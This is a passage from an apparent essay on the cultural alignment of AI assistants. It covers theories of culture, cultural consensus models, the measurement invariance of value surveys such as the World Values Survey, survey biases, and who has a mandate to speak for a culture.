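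The objections to any description of a culture therefore count most against using it to decide what a particular person should do or hear. An assistant could instead use the description to warn the woman how her parents might react, then ask her whether they are like that. If Country A were left out of the training, the assistant would still rely on cultural assumptions absorbed from other texts, probably the Western default that Tao and colleagues found. People in Country A can dispute a written description of themselves, but they have no easy way to find and correct one that exists only in a model's parameters.

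## Describing a culture without treating its members as alike

Defenders of cultural representativeness can accept most of the anthropologists' criticisms and still face what the political theorist Alan Patten (2011), in *Rethinking Culture*, calls the dilemma of essentialism. If a culture is a set of values that all its members share, then Country A has no culture, because 30% of its people reject obedience. If a culture is something looser, these defenders need to explain how to tell one culture from another. Patten was writing about minority rights, but a developer faces the same dilemma and also has to decide what the assistant should say.

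### Culture as a matter of degree

One option is to stop requiring that members share everything. Five people in the woman's district might each have four of five habits, such as sending money home and asking their parents before they marry, with each person lacking a different one. No habit is common to all five people, but any two of them share three. They therefore form a recognisable cluster, even though no single habit defines it.

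The anthropologist Christoph Brumann defended the word "culture" in roughly this sense in *Writing for Culture* (1999). He uses it for clusters of concepts, emotions and practices that arise when people interact regularly, and he distinguishes it from ethnicity and identity. In an encyclopedia entry, *Culture* (Brumann, 2026), he points out that most Japanese people greet each other differently from most Italians, and that anthropologists would still need a name for such differences if they banned the word "culture". He concedes that the sceptics seem to have won, since his colleagues now speak of particular cultures much less often.

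Brumann thinks that almost everyone now belongs to many overlapping "circles of sharing". When he did fieldwork in Kyoto, the urban planners knew German planning law in more detail than he did, although he is German and some of them had never been to Germany. On this view, the woman in Country A belongs to one circle with people in her district, another with the nurses she works with and another with people her age. The assistant can expect her to have something in common with each group, but it has no reason to assume that she believes in obedience.

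Patten doubts that degrees of similarity can pick out cultures. If members must hold a certain number of beliefs from a list, a high threshold excludes dissenters who have lived in the group all their lives, while a low one includes outsiders. Brumann's defenders could reply that a culture needs no exact boundary, just as people can talk about a forest without agreeing on where it ends. But a survey team has to decide whom to interview before it can look for clusters, and it usually chooses them by country. The reply also leaves Abu-Lughod's Bedouin poets unexplained, because clustering still counts each person as either having a belief or lacking it.

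### Shared upbringing instead of shared beliefs

Patten defines a culture by what formed its members. People share a culture to the extent that the same distinctive institutions and practices shaped them, including schools, workplaces, media, government and language. He compares this to how many biologists define a species. Individual animals vary too much to be defined by a list of traits, so these biologists look for a population that has bred separately from others. Patten looks for separate upbringing instead, so the children of immigrants can fully join a culture within a generation or two.

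Patten develops the idea through the case of Misael, a Machiguenga man from the Peruvian Amazon who was famous for his skill with a bow. Misael moved his family to a river town because its school was better. His children will speak Spanish, learn from non-Machiguenga teachers and later work for non-Machiguenga bosses. Patten agrees with John Terborgh, who reported the case, that a culture is being lost. He thinks this is because the Machiguenga are losing control over how the next generation grows up, even though Misael chose to move. He doesn't attribute the loss to the children giving up archery, since the Machiguenga had been changing for centuries through contact with the Incas, missionaries and rubber companies.

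By contrast, Patten counts Quebec's culture as continuous, even though its values and institutions changed dramatically during the Quiet Revolution of the 1950s and 1960s. He does so because French-speaking Quebecers had raised the generation that made those changes and went on to raise the next one.

This is a strong reply to the complaint that cultural descriptions leave out dissenters. Siblings react differently to the same upbringing, and so do people from the same country. Country A shaped the woman who rejects obedience as much as the father who demands it. Patten also argues that when the same institutions prepare boys and girls for different roles, the result is one gendered culture rather than two. Daughters' views on marriage are then part of Country A's culture, however much they differ from fathers' views.

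Patten's account also partly supports using countries as units. He accepts that cousins on opposite sides of a border may belong to different cultures, since each state runs its own schools and courts. But language shapes people too, and it can vary within a state, so a country may contain several cultures and a person may belong to more than one. The woman could share one culture with her compatriots and another with her cousins across the border.

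The political theorist William James Booth objected that this account is circular, has unacceptable implications and fails to explain an important case. Patten (2013) rejects all three charges in *Cultural Preservation and Liberal Values*. But the worry about circularity is understandable, because one of Patten's signs that a culture controls a school is that most of the teachers and decision-makers belong to that culture. An observer has to know who belongs before applying the test.

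Developers face a different difficulty because the account identifies a group but not its values. Country A's schools and families shaped both the 70% who gave one answer and the 30% who gave the other, so neither answer represents the culture better. This favours a target that covers the range of answers over one that averages them.

The account also changes what it would take to preserve a culture. Patten counts media and popular culture among the influences that form people, and an assistant that millions of teenagers consult would presumably count too. If so, continuity depends on who controls the assistant. A locally run model that encouraged daughters to choose would not disrupt the way Country A passes on its culture, but a foreign company's model could, even if it repeated the 70% view perfectly.

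### Groups that other people define

People can also become a group because others treat them as one. Patten separates culture from identity, which includes how other people classify someone, but he notes that discrimination and segregation can push people into a common experience. The sociologist Tariq Modood argued for recognising religious groups without essentialism in *Anti-essentialism, multiculturalism and the 'recognition' of religious groups* (1998). According to *Multiculturalism Without Multiple Cultures?*, a commentary on Modood and the political theorist Anne Phillips, Modood prefers the term "identity" to "culture" or "group".

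Suppose landlords in the capital turn away people who speak the woman's minority language. The speakers then have a problem in common, whatever they believe about marriage. An assistant that refused to consider groups might tell her to rent a flat and wait for her parents to calm down, without accounting for how hard it would be for her to find one. But the landlords' prejudice is not evidence of what the speakers value. Modood (2020), in *Islamophobia and normative sociology*, similarly warns that scholars who treat Muslim identity mainly as something others impose can neglect how Muslims see themselves and what they do.

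A group may also choose to describe itself as if its members all had something essential in common. The literary theorist Gayatri Chakravorty Spivak called this strategic essentialism. In her account, people may do this provided that they have a definite political purpose and are open about that purpose. Emory University's introduction to her work quotes her original wording, "a strategic use of positivist essentialism in a scrupulously visible political interest", which she wrote about the Subaltern Studies group, historians who challenged the official history of India.

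Spivak later complained that people had treated strategic essentialism as "a union ticket for essentialism" and had ignored the strategy. She gave up the phrase but kept the concept. In the interview *In a Word* (Spivak and Rooney), she suggests understanding the concept as a continuing critique of essentialism.

Her reservations apply especially to AI. Speakers of the minority language might campaign under the slogan "Our people marry for love" to stop the assistant from quoting the national majority to their children. The campaigners know that some of their families arrange marriages, and they can drop the slogan once they have won. But a model trained on their leaflets may learn only that these people marry for love, and may keep repeating it to a young woman whose parents have already chosen her husband.

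### The values a model has anyway

Defenders of cultural alignment can also cite the Western default that Tao and colleagues found. If the developer leaves Country A out on principle, the assistant may give the woman advice that would suit someone in Finland, and it may be poor at predicting what her father will do next.

This argument shows that a model without cultural descriptions wouldn't be neutral, but it gives much less support to any particular replacement for the default. The developer could switch to Country A's average, train the assistant to present a range of views, or train it to ask the woman about her family. The default doesn't exactly match any group's outlook either, since Vicario and colleagues found a model that condemned bribery and fare-dodging more harshly than most populations do. Whether a default resembles Finnish opinion or Country A's local average also doesn't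 determine whether it is right.

### Estimating shared answers from agreement

A developer who accepts these replies still needs a way to find out what, if anything, people in a group share. Anthropologists have had one since *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986), which starts from a common problem in fieldwork. An anthropologist asks people which illnesses are contagious, for example, and they disagree. The anthropologist doesn't know the locally accepted answers or which people are well informed.

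Their solution, cultural consensus theory, relies on the fact that people who know a subject tend to agree about it, while people who are guessing agree only by chance. The theory assumes that one set of shared answers applies to everyone, that people answer independently, and that each person is equally likely to know the answer to every question. Person i knows an answer with probability Dᵢ, which Romney and colleagues call "cultural competence", and otherwise picks one of L options at random. The chance that two people give the same answer is then

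P(match) = DᵢDⱼ + (1 − DᵢDⱼ)/L

Researchers can observe how often two people match. If Mᵢⱼ is that proportion, rearranging the formula gives

DᵢDⱼ = (L × Mᵢⱼ − 1)/(L − 1)

Suppose three people answer a long list of yes/no questions. The first and second agree on 86% of them, the first and third on 72.5%, and the second and third on 70%.

1. Correcting for guesses gives D₁D₂ = 0.72, D₁D₃ = 0.45 and D₂D₃ = 0.40.
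2. Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third leaves D₁² = 0.81, so D₁ is 0.9.
3. It follows that D₂ is 0.8 and D₃ is 0.5.
4. The answers of more competent people then count for more. If the first person says yes to a question and the other two say no, the shared answer is probably no, but with a probability of only 59%.

With more people there are more equations than unknowns, so a computer looks for the scores that fit best. It uses factor analysis, which explains many correlations by a few underlying factors.

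Romney and colleagues tested the method on 41 students, who answered 40 true-or-false general knowledge questions. The researchers didn't give the program the correct answers. Its estimates of how much each student knew correlated at 0.93 with estimates from their actual scores, and it recovered 39 of the 40 answers. Using answers from only four of the students, it recovered 37.

The method can also reveal that there is no consensus. If everyone draws on the same shared answers, one factor should be several times as large as the next, and everyone should have a positive score on it. Among the students, the largest factor was about five times the size of the second. Suppose that the 70% and the 30% in Country A each have their own consistent answers about family life, and that the two camps' answers match no more often than chance. If people in both camps are equally competent, the largest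 factor will be only about 2.3 times the size of the second (70/30), and each factor will describe one camp. If the camps instead give opposite answers, people in one camp will get negative scores, which is inconsistent with everyone sharing the same answers. Either result is a reason for the developer to analyse the camps separately rather than look for one answer.

Small groups also become easier to describe. Twelve young women who speak the minority language are too few for a reliable percentage, but Romney and colleagues expect six to ten people to be enough to establish shared answers on a subject on which people largely agree.

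The wording of the questions matters because the theory is about shared knowledge rather than personal preference. If an interviewer asks whether adult children should obey their parents about marriage, the woman says no and gets a low score, as if she misunderstood her own culture. If the interviewer asks what most families in her district expect, she and her father may well give the same answer. She can score as highly as he does while rejecting the expectation, and the assistant can tell her about the expectation without assuming that she agrees with it. As in any other questionnaire, it remains unclear what the families mean by "obey."

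Agreement doesn't make an answer correct, either. The program got only one question wrong, a statement that the star of *Spartacus* was called Burton. It marked the statement true because most of the students thought it was. The film's cast list shows that the star was Kirk Douglas, but no similar record can settle whether a daughter should obey.

### Consensus among people and among models

Pothugunta and Lalor (2026) applied the theory to language models in *Carefully Considering Culture*, using the seventh wave of the WVS. They chose five countries with little ethnic diversity (Armenia, Germany, Greece, Japan and the Netherlands) and five with a lot (Colombia, Malaysia, Mexico, Peru and the United States). They asked ten models how someone from each country would answer 146 questions in 12 domains, using six versions of the prompt. This gave them 60 sets of answers per country to compare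 with the human respondents' answers.

For each domain, they estimated one consensus among the people and another among the models, and counted how often the two matched. They also measured agreement within each group as the share of variation explained by the largest factor. In the table, a positive gap means that the models agreed with one another more than the people did.

| Domain | Same answer, less diverse countries | Same answer, more diverse countries | Gap in unity, less diverse (points) | Gap in unity, more diverse (points) |
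|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption | 88% | 80% | +12 | +23 |
| Religious values | 80% | 100% | +18 | +17 |
| Social values and norms | 63% | 61% | +7 | +4 |
| Science and technology | 48% | 36% | +15 | +20 |
| Economic values | 32% | 28% | +8 | +14 |
| Ethical values | 50% | 34% | −22 | −10 |
| Happiness and well-being | 36% | 44% | −31 | −3 |

On corruption and religion, the models' answers mostly matched the ones people share but overstated how much people agree. On science and economic values, the models' answers agreed with one another but usually differed from people's. On well-being in the less diverse countries, people's answers agreed far more than the models' did. But the sample questions for that domain are about whether a family has gone without food, medicine or income in the past year, so this failure probably has more to do with living conditions than with values.

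The study's design partly explains the exaggerated agreement. Half of the ten models, all of them older ones, belong to the Qwen family, and each model answered every question six times. These answers aren't independent, although the theory requires them to be, and related models will give similar answers about Peru whether or not the answers are accurate. When Pothugunta and Lalor analysed each model separately, the domain still made the most difference, though larger models tended to show more unity.

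Pothugunta and Lalor's version of the method is poor at finding more than one consensus in a country. It fits a single set of shared answers to each country and domain, even in Peru, where two people chosen at random belong to different ethnic groups about two-thirds of the time. It also ignores the minus sign on negative scores, so a respondent who consistently gives the opposite answer to everyone else can look highly competent. Romney and colleagues would have taken the negative score as a warning. Pothugunta and Lalor leave the study of subcultures to future work.

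The woman's question falls closest to social values and norms, where the models' shared answer differed from people's on nearly four in ten questions. On religion, the models were much better at finding the majority view than at showing how many people don't share it. An assistant with the same weakness might correctly tell her what her congregation expects but leave her thinking that nobody in it would take her side.

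## Turning survey answers into a target for a model

Suppose the developer trains the assistant on Country A's survey answers. The 70% figure then becomes a target, and the assistant learns every distortion the survey introduced, along with what people really think. Some of those distortions come from the wording of the question.

### What a shared scale requires

Measurement invariance is the condition that survey questions measure the same thing in the same way in every group under comparison. Researchers usually define it with an equation for how one person comes to give an answer:

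answer = intercept + loading × underlying value + error

The underlying value is how strongly the person favours, say, obedience to parents, which nobody can observe directly. The loading is how much the answer rises when that value rises by one unit. The intercept is the expected answer from someone whose underlying value is zero, so anything that shifts everyone's answers by the same amount changes it. The error covers one person's slips and moods.

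Davidov, Schmidt and Schwartz (2008), in *Bringing Values Back In*, describe three levels of invariance, each stricter than the one before:

- Configural invariance means that the same questions go with the same value in every country. It fails if a question about obedience reflects respect for parents in one country and religious belief in another.
- Metric invariance means that the loadings are equal too. If the loading is 1 in one country and 0.5 in another, the same real difference between two people looks half as large in the second country.
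- Scalar invariance means that the intercepts are also equal. Researchers need all three levels before they can compare countries' averages.

Suppose a five-point question asks whether adult children should obey their parents about marriage. People in Country A and neighbouring Country C favour obedience equally strongly, with an underlying average of 3 and a loading of 1 in both. But Country A's translator chose a milder verb, closer to "listen to" than to "obey", and people agree with it more readily, which raises the intercept there from 0 to 0.5.

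- Country C: 0 + 1 × 3 = 3.0
- Country A: 0.5 + 1 × 3 = 3.5

The scores differ by 0.5 even though the values are the same. A model tuned to both scores learns that people in Country A care more about obedience. When the 24-year-old woman asks for advice in her own words, the assistant leans towards her parents' side because of a verb in the questionnaire.

A bigger sample wouldn't remove errors that shift a whole country's answers, such as those caused by a translation or a method of interviewing. Akaliyski and colleagues' "miracle of aggregation" removes errors that vary from person to person. Sokolov (2018), in *The Index of Emancipative Values*, adds a second error term to the equation for country-wide shifts, and averaging 1,200 answers doesn't reduce it. The averages can still have a reliability of 0.99, because the reliability formula counts a half-point shift caused by translation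 as a real difference between the countries.

To look for such errors, researchers need several questions about the same value. If people in Country A score high on all of them, they probably hold the value more strongly, but if they score high on only one, that question is suspect. Researchers usually test for this with multiple-group confirmatory factor analysis. They fit the equation to all the countries at once, then require the loadings to be equal across countries, and then the intercepts, and check how much worse the fit becomes. The test will miss an error that shifts the answers to every question in a country by a similar amount.

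It also can't be used to check a single question in isolation. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* nevertheless bases its fine-tuning on one WVS question, about the importance of God, partly because country averages differ so much on it. China's average is 2.8 on a ten-point scale. Some of the gap between China and more religious countries may come from what the Chinese word for God brings to mind, but we can't tell from one question.

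### How two surveys performed

Davidov and colleagues tested the 21 portrait questions in the first round of the European Social Survey, with 39,596 people in 20 countries. They first had to merge some of Schwartz's ten values, such as conformity and tradition, because people's answers didn't separate them clearly. The seven that remained passed the configural and metric tests, with a score of 0.91 on both on a fit index that runs from 0 to 1. When they also required equal intercepts across countries, the score fell to 0.82, and they rejected scalar invariance.

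So Europeans seem to understand the portraits in similar ways, but researchers still can't rank all 20 countries by their averages. Comparisons between fewer countries sometimes work. Davidov and colleagues could compare Denmark with Spain after letting the intercepts of five questions differ between the two countries. Spaniards then rated security 0.91 points higher than Danes did on a six-point scale, and conformity and tradition 0.10 points higher. Comparing a country with its own past is easier. In *A Cross-Country and Cross-Time Comparison of the Human Values Measurements*, Davidov (2008) found that value averages were comparable between the first two rounds within each of 19 countries.

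The World Values Survey has done worse. Alemán and Woods (2016) tested the two axes of the cultural map, and the newer indexes that Welzel developed from them, on WVS data from 1981 to 2014. As Sokolov reports, they concluded that most of these value scores are comparable only among a small number of rich Western societies. One of the newer indexes measures "emancipative values", meaning how far people claim authority over their own lives and grant it to others. It combines 12 questions in four groups:

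- autonomy (whether children should learn independence and imagination, and whether obedience matters less)
- choice (whether divorce, abortion and homosexuality are acceptable)
- equality (between men and women in education, jobs and politics)
- voice (free speech, and people's say in government and at work)

Alemán and Woods tested this index in only four of Welzel's ten cultural zones, three of them represented by a single country each. Sokolov repeated this with all ten zones, and the index failed even the configural test. In every zone, at least one question was barely related to the rest of its group, or was related in the opposite direction from the one the theory predicts.

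Only the choice questions passed the stricter tests, and they did so in a Bayesian version that tolerates small differences between countries. Sokolov warns that researchers are still working out how much difference to tolerate. *Measurement Invariance of Liberal and Authoritarian Notions of Democracy* reports that later simulations favoured limits at least five times as strict as the original ones.

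The choice questions concern sexual morality, on which countries differ most, so a developer has some reason to trust Country A's averages there. The developer has less reason to trust its average on obedience, because that question belongs to the autonomy group, which failed.

### What a failed test proves

Welzel and Inglehart replied to Alemán and Woods in *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence* (2016). They argued that culture exists at the level of groups, so it doesn't matter if answers to the questions correlate weakly among individuals. In their view, a good measure predicts other important facts about societies. They also see the index as a sum of distinct parts, like a decathlon score, which adds up ten events whether or not good sprinters also throw well. In a response that Rudnev (2016) published as *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*, Welzel complained that scholars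 who insist on internal coherence often discard measures with strong links to the outside world.

Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Invariance?*, added a mathematical argument. When a country's average lies near the end of a scale, its people's answers can't vary much, so their answers to related questions can't correlate strongly. Suppose 2% of people in one country accept homosexuality and 20% accept divorce. Even if everyone who accepts homosexuality also accepts divorce, the correlation between the two yes/no answers can't exceed 0.29. In a country where the figures are 40% and 58%, the maximum is 0.69. Arithmetic alone could therefore make it look as if people in the two countries understood the questions differently.

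Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2022) raised three objections in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*. They found too little theoretical support for treating the index as a sum of separate parts. They pointed out that some forms of factor analysis suit answers on short scales, because those methods estimate the attitudes behind the answers instead of correlating the answers directly. They also argued that checking a measure against outside facts already assumes that its scores are comparable.

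Sokolov's results support the second and third objections. The index failed even though he used a method designed for short scales, so the ceiling on correlations is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Errors that affect whole countries can also strengthen the links that Welzel relies on. The raw choice averages correlated at −0.50 with people's willingness to fight for their country, and at −0.44 after Sokolov adjusted the averages for measurement error, so the distortion in this case was modest.

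The two sides still disagree. In *Against the Mainstream* (2023), Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert maintained that failed tests are inconclusive when countries' averages are far apart. *Rethinking Measurement Equivalence in Comparative Political Research* (2024) then examined questions on sexual emancipation and traced nearly all the differences between countries' results to how widely answers varied within each country.

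A developer needs evidence that people understood the questions alike. Welzel's camp has a good case that a failed test doesn't prove people misunderstood them, but that doesn't show that they understood them alike. The defence that the index predicts democracy is also more useful to political scientists than to developers. Across 58 countries, the emancipative index correlates at 0.83 with a measure of effective democracy. An error of half a point in Country A alone would hardly change that figure, but it would affect every conversation the assistant has there. The choice and equality groups together also explain almost as much of the variation in democracy as the full index does (66% against 69%), so the index's success is weak evidence about the questions on obedience.

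If the index is a sum of separate parts, countries can reach the same total with different answers. An assistant could match Country A's total and still be wrong about its answers on daughters and parents.

AI researchers often pass over the dispute. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) call the map's two axes "validated". They turn real respondents' answers into short descriptions of people, have models answer as those people, and measure how far the models' averages are from the country's own. Using the descriptions reduced this error, most of all for countries that training data represents poorly, such as Ghana. But a smaller error means only that the model's answers are closer to the recorded ones, including any bias in them. Nine of the ten test countries also lie at the edges of the map, and by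 Welzel's own arithmetic, averages near the end of a scale are the hardest to check.

Wightman and colleagues are an exception. They cite Alemán and Woods's warning and used the European Social Survey partly because its value questions have passed stricter tests.

### Habits of answering, politeness and fear

People also differ in how they use rating scales. Some prefer the ends, others prefer the middle, and some agree with almost any statement. Sokolov gives the example of two countries where nearly everyone is equally favourable to something and could honestly answer 3 or 4 on a four-point scale. If people in one country like extreme answers and people in the other avoid them, the averages will approach 4 and 3. That gap is a third of the scale's range and comes entirely from answering style. Sokolov adds that the differences in answering style researchers find between countries are often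 small.

A developer can check for automatic agreement by comparing answers to a statement and its opposite. Suppose 70% of respondents in Country A agree that adult children should obey their parents about marriage, and 55% of the same sample agree that adults should choose their own spouse. At least 25% of the sample must have agreed with both. Some of them may hold a view that reconciles the two statements, while others may have agreed out of politeness to the interviewer.

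Politeness affects survey answers more when someone is listening. In the first round of the European Social Survey, 86% of respondents answered the value questions with the interviewer present. Nearly all respondents in Finland and Sweden, and about half in Norway, returned them by post. A Finn could admit to wanting wealth or disliking tradition without an interviewer listening, so part of the difference between Finland and Greece could come from the interviewer's presence. In Country A, the interviewer may be a stranger of the father's age, and the father may be in the room, so the woman might say that daughters should obey just to avoid trouble that evening.

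Where governments punish dissent, people have stronger reasons to hide their views. Researchers can estimate how many do so with a list experiment, which lets people answer without revealing themselves. In Country A, it could work like this:

1. Interviewers divide respondents into two groups at random. They read the first group three harmless statements and ask how many each person agrees with, but not which ones.
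2. They read the second group the same three statements plus a fourth, that adult children should obey their parents about marriage.
3. If the first group agrees with 1.60 statements on average and the second with 2.15, the difference of 0.55 means that about 55% agree with the fourth.

Compared with the 70% who favour obedience when asked directly, that estimate would suggest that about 15% of adults claim to favour it without believing in it. With 1,200 respondents, the method's margin of error is roughly 10 percentage points, compared with about 3 for a direct question.

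List experiments have found different amounts of concealment. *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (Carter, Carter and Schick, 2024) found that more than 90% of respondents supported the Chinese Communist Party when asked directly, but only 50% to 70% did so in list experiments. *Is Putin's Popularity Real?* (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2017) put Vladimir Putin's support in early 2015 at about 80%, within 10 points of the direct answer, and concluded that most of it was genuine. A developer therefore has reason to check survey answers collected under a repressive government, but can't infer the size of the error from the repression alone.

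Both experiments asked about rulers, and marriage is a safer subject for most people. But the choice questions, which did best in Sokolov's tests, ask about homosexuality, a crime in dozens of countries. If everyone there hides a tolerant view on all three choice questions, their answers will be consistent with one another, but the average will still be wrong. The sixth-wave questionnaires in Kuwait and Egypt left out at least one of the choice questions.

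### Missing people and old answers

Every survey leaves some people out. The European Social Survey covers people aged 15 and over in private households, which excludes people living in prisons, barracks and care homes. If Country A's survey has a similar rule, a young nurse who lives in a hospital hostel cannot be selected. Researchers can give more weight to answers from groups that seldom respond, but only by using characteristics they have recorded, such as age and sex. A daughter who left home over a marriage may differ from other women her age in ways that weighting cannot correct for.

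Missing some people in a survey often changes a national average only modestly. If a survey finds 70% support for obedience but misses 5% of adults, all of whom reject it, the true figure is 66.5%. The omission matters more for a range target, because the people the survey misses may be the only ones who hold a particular view.

Refusals can do more damage to the average. Suppose 15% of respondents decline to answer the marriage question and 70% of the rest favour obedience. Support among all respondents could be anywhere from about 60% to 75%, depending on what the silent ones think. Abels and colleagues accept only questions with less than 20% of the answers missing in each country, which still allows a range of up to 20 points. Gaps also remove whole countries from the map. Nguyen and Ahmad could place only 88 countries with complete data on all ten indicators, compared with 107 in Tao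 and colleagues' study. (Their main concern is the further error that comes from questioning the model.)

Most recent work uses the seventh wave of the WVS, which covers 93,728 people in 64 countries, interviewed between 2017 and 2022. Wightman and colleagues point out that some interviews took place during the Covid-19 pandemic. The pandemic may have affected answers about happiness or trust in other people, and two countries' answers may differ partly because of what happened between their surveys. *Aligned but Flattened* (2026), which also relies on the WVS, acknowledges doubts about how current and representative the data are, but treats them as a problem for the whole field.

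If Country A's interviews took place in 2018, the woman was 16, too young for a survey of adults. Suppose 15% of today's adults were too young to take part, half of them favour obedience, and everyone else's views are unchanged. National support for obedience would then have fallen only from 70% to 67%. Generations replace one another slowly, which helps to explain why countries keep their places on the cultural map. But the old data include nobody her age, and the assistant may talk mostly to young people. A new marriage law or a war could also change opinion much faster. The European Social Survey is more recent, but it covers only Europe and Israel.

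### From a principle to a case

Even an honest, recent and well-translated survey answer may be about a general principle, while the woman is asking about a particular marriage. Schwartz's theory defines values as goals that apply across situations and often conflict. Her father may rate both conformity and the welfare of people close to him highly, but those scores don't show what he would do if she were miserable with the man he had chosen.

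People can also endorse the same word but mean different things by it. *Measurement Invariance of Liberal and Authoritarian Notions of Democracy* describes a study of support for democracy by Kirsch and Welzel (2019). They found that in most autocracies where democracy is popular, people's idea of it combined free elections with nearly the opposite, including the belief that military or religious rule can be an essential part of democracy. A developer who recorded such a country as "supports democracy" would have learned only that people there like the word. Welzel thus accepts that a word's meaning can differ between countries, but he objects to inferring this from a failed invariance test. He and Kirsch instead asked people what they thought democracy involved.

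A survey about marriage could do something similar by describing cases. Suppose that 70% of people in Country A say that adult children should obey their parents. Among the same respondents, 90% might say so if the fiancé has a record of violence, 45% if the parents dislike his family's social standing, and 20% if the parents want their daughter to marry a much older man to settle a debt. These figures are all consistent with the 70%, but each would lead to different advice. (Whether the majority's view of a case should guide the assistant at all is a separate question.) However, a survey can describe only a few cases, and the woman's own will probably not be among them.

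### What to check before using a survey question

1. Read the question in each language that interviewers used, and have bilingual speakers translate it back.
2. Look for an invariance test that covers these countries and this group of questions. If averages failed it, compare the country only with its own past, or with the few countries that passed together.
3. If the question stands alone, find others on the same topic, including one with the opposite wording.
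4. Find out who was present at the interview, whether the method varied between countries, and whether an honest answer could have got someone into trouble.
5. Count the refusals, and work out the highest and lowest figures they allow.
6. Compare the people in the sample with the people who will use the assistant, especially by age and living arrangements.
7. Record the year of the interviews next to the number, and set a date for replacing it.
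8. Put two or three concrete cases to a small local sample. If their judgements depart from the general answer, don't use that answer as a target for advice.

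## Deciding who may speak for a culture

Even when a survey sets the target, someone must choose the questions and decide what the answers mean for advice. Many developers would find it simpler to ask someone in Country A what its cultural values are. Whoever they ask gains power over the assistant, as a hypothetical example shows.

1. The developer has promised an assistant that represents Country A, and asks the Ministry of Culture for help. The ministry replies that obedience to parents, at any age, is a national value.
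2. The developer trains the assistant on this statement and gives the same statement to its testers.
3. The testers mark any answer that leaves the choice to a daughter as an error, and the developer trains those answers away.
4. The assistant passes the test, so the developer advertises it as culturally accurate.
5. A women's group complains. The developer answers that a foreign company has no business overruling the local culture.

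The ministry never had to win an argument about marriage. It may be right about what most people think, since 70% of adults favour obedience. But the assistant now applies the majority's opinion to everyone, and the women's group has to prove that it belongs to the culture before anyone will listen to it. British officials gave Brahmin scholars a similar advantage by asking them what Hindu tradition required.

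In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), the political theorist Hanna Pitkin separates two meanings of "represent" that apply here. A representative can stand for people by resembling them, as a good sample does, or act for them, as a lawyer or a member of parliament does. Resembling people doesn't give someone the right to make decisions for them, and a lawyer can act for a client without resembling the client. A spokesperson for a culture usually lacks the resemblance, the right to make decisions, or both.

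### Seven candidates

| Candidate | Source of its mandate | Whom it tends to leave out | How a dissenter could contest it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | Elections, if they are free; otherwise control of the state | The opposition, and minorities without political weight | Votes, courts and newspapers, where these are independent |
| Religious leaders | Training, office and the acceptance of believers | Doubters, other faiths and often women | Appeal to a rival authority, or leave |
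| Appointed experts | Knowledge, and the choice of whoever appointed them | People whom scholars have neglected | Publish contrary evidence |
| Paid annotators | A contract | People who lack the time, language or internet access for the job | Almost no way, unless the company publishes its instructions |
| Community organisations | Members, or long service to a community | Non-members, and members who lost an internal dispute | Stand for office, or found a rival group |
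| Citizens' panel | Random selection and a fair debate | People who decline the invitation, and very small groups | A minority report, or a new panel |
| Survey sample | Resemblance to the population | People the survey can't reach | Reanalyse the data, if they are public |

An elected government has the clearest authority to act for a country, but its mandate is less specific than it may appear. If a party wins 52% of the vote on a 60% turnout, about 31% of the electorate chose it, and few of those voters based their choice on how other people's daughters should be treated.

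Annotators have the weakest claim to speak for a culture, although they have had much influence. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how about 40 contractors helped to train one of the models that led to ChatGPT. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that the model was aligned partly with their own preferences, because they wrote the contractors' instructions and settled hard cases. An annotator from Country A in a similar job would have little chance to object to the instructions.

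Survey respondents also lose control of their answers once researchers classify them. MacMurray van Liemt and colleagues wanted to give people "representational agency", the power to define their own culture. But they adapted their 11 categories from an existing scheme and used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to sort people's answers into them. One Japanese respondent listed shrines, temples, a Buddhist festival, visits to graves and New Year visits to shrines. Gemini labelled this as architecture, events, customs and values, but not as religious rituals. The team checked 258 answers by hand and judged 97% of the labels accurate, though they relied on Google Translate for some languages. The respondent could not correct the labels. A category such as "architecture" can therefore rank first partly because of how someone else sorted the answers.

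A citizens' panel can correct its own record, but its voting rule matters. Suppose 25 adults chosen at random in Country A decide by majority vote whether the assistant should recommend obedience. If each has a 70% chance of favouring it and nobody changes their mind, the panel will say yes about 98% of the time. The vote would turn a 70% opinion into a rule for everyone, just as an average target does. A panel adds something only if its members debate first and can reach a different kind of answer, such as a rule that the assistant stay neutral.

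Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) came closer to this in *Collective Constitutional AI*. They invited about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. Software sorted the participants into two groups by opinion, and the researchers kept rules with support in both. A dissenting group could therefore block a rule, which it can't do in a survey. Anthropic and its partner, the Collective Intelligence Project, still chose the country, the method and the threshold for agreement.

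Community organisations often know the most about a small group. Te Hiku Media, a broadcaster that belongs to Māori tribes in the far north of New Zealand, built its own speech recognition and lets others use its data only for projects that benefit Māori. It has a good mandate to protect recordings of people's grandparents, but would have a weaker one to tell young Māori whom to marry, and it doesn't claim that role.

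A developer can ask each spokesperson only about what their mandate covers. In Country A, the justice ministry can explain the marriage law, a cleric can explain which ceremonies his own school of the faith accepts, and an anthropologist can describe how families in the border district usually settle quarrels. Their accounts help the woman, although none of them has authority over her decision, and no one has to speak for the whole culture.

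### "Asian values"

Governments claimed to speak for cultures long before chatbots existed. In the spring of 1993, Asian governments met in Bangkok to prepare for a United Nations conference on human rights. In their declaration, they accepted that rights are universal but added that everyone should bear in mind "national and regional particularities". A few days earlier, more than 100 Asian non-governmental organisations had met in the same city and declared that nobody should tolerate cultural practices that violate universal rights, including women's rights.

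Lee Kuan Yew, prime minister of Singapore from 1959 to 1990, became the best-known defender of "Asian values", but in *Culture Is Destiny* (1994), a *Foreign Affairs* interview with Fareed Zakaria, he said there was no single Asian model and limited his claims mainly to East Asia. He argued that people there see the individual as part of a family and the family as part of a wider society, so they put social order before an individual's freedom to do as he likes. He admired much about America but blamed its crime and drugs on too much individual freedom. He said he had no wish to reform America, but he objected when Americans pressed their system on societies where he thought it wouldn't work.

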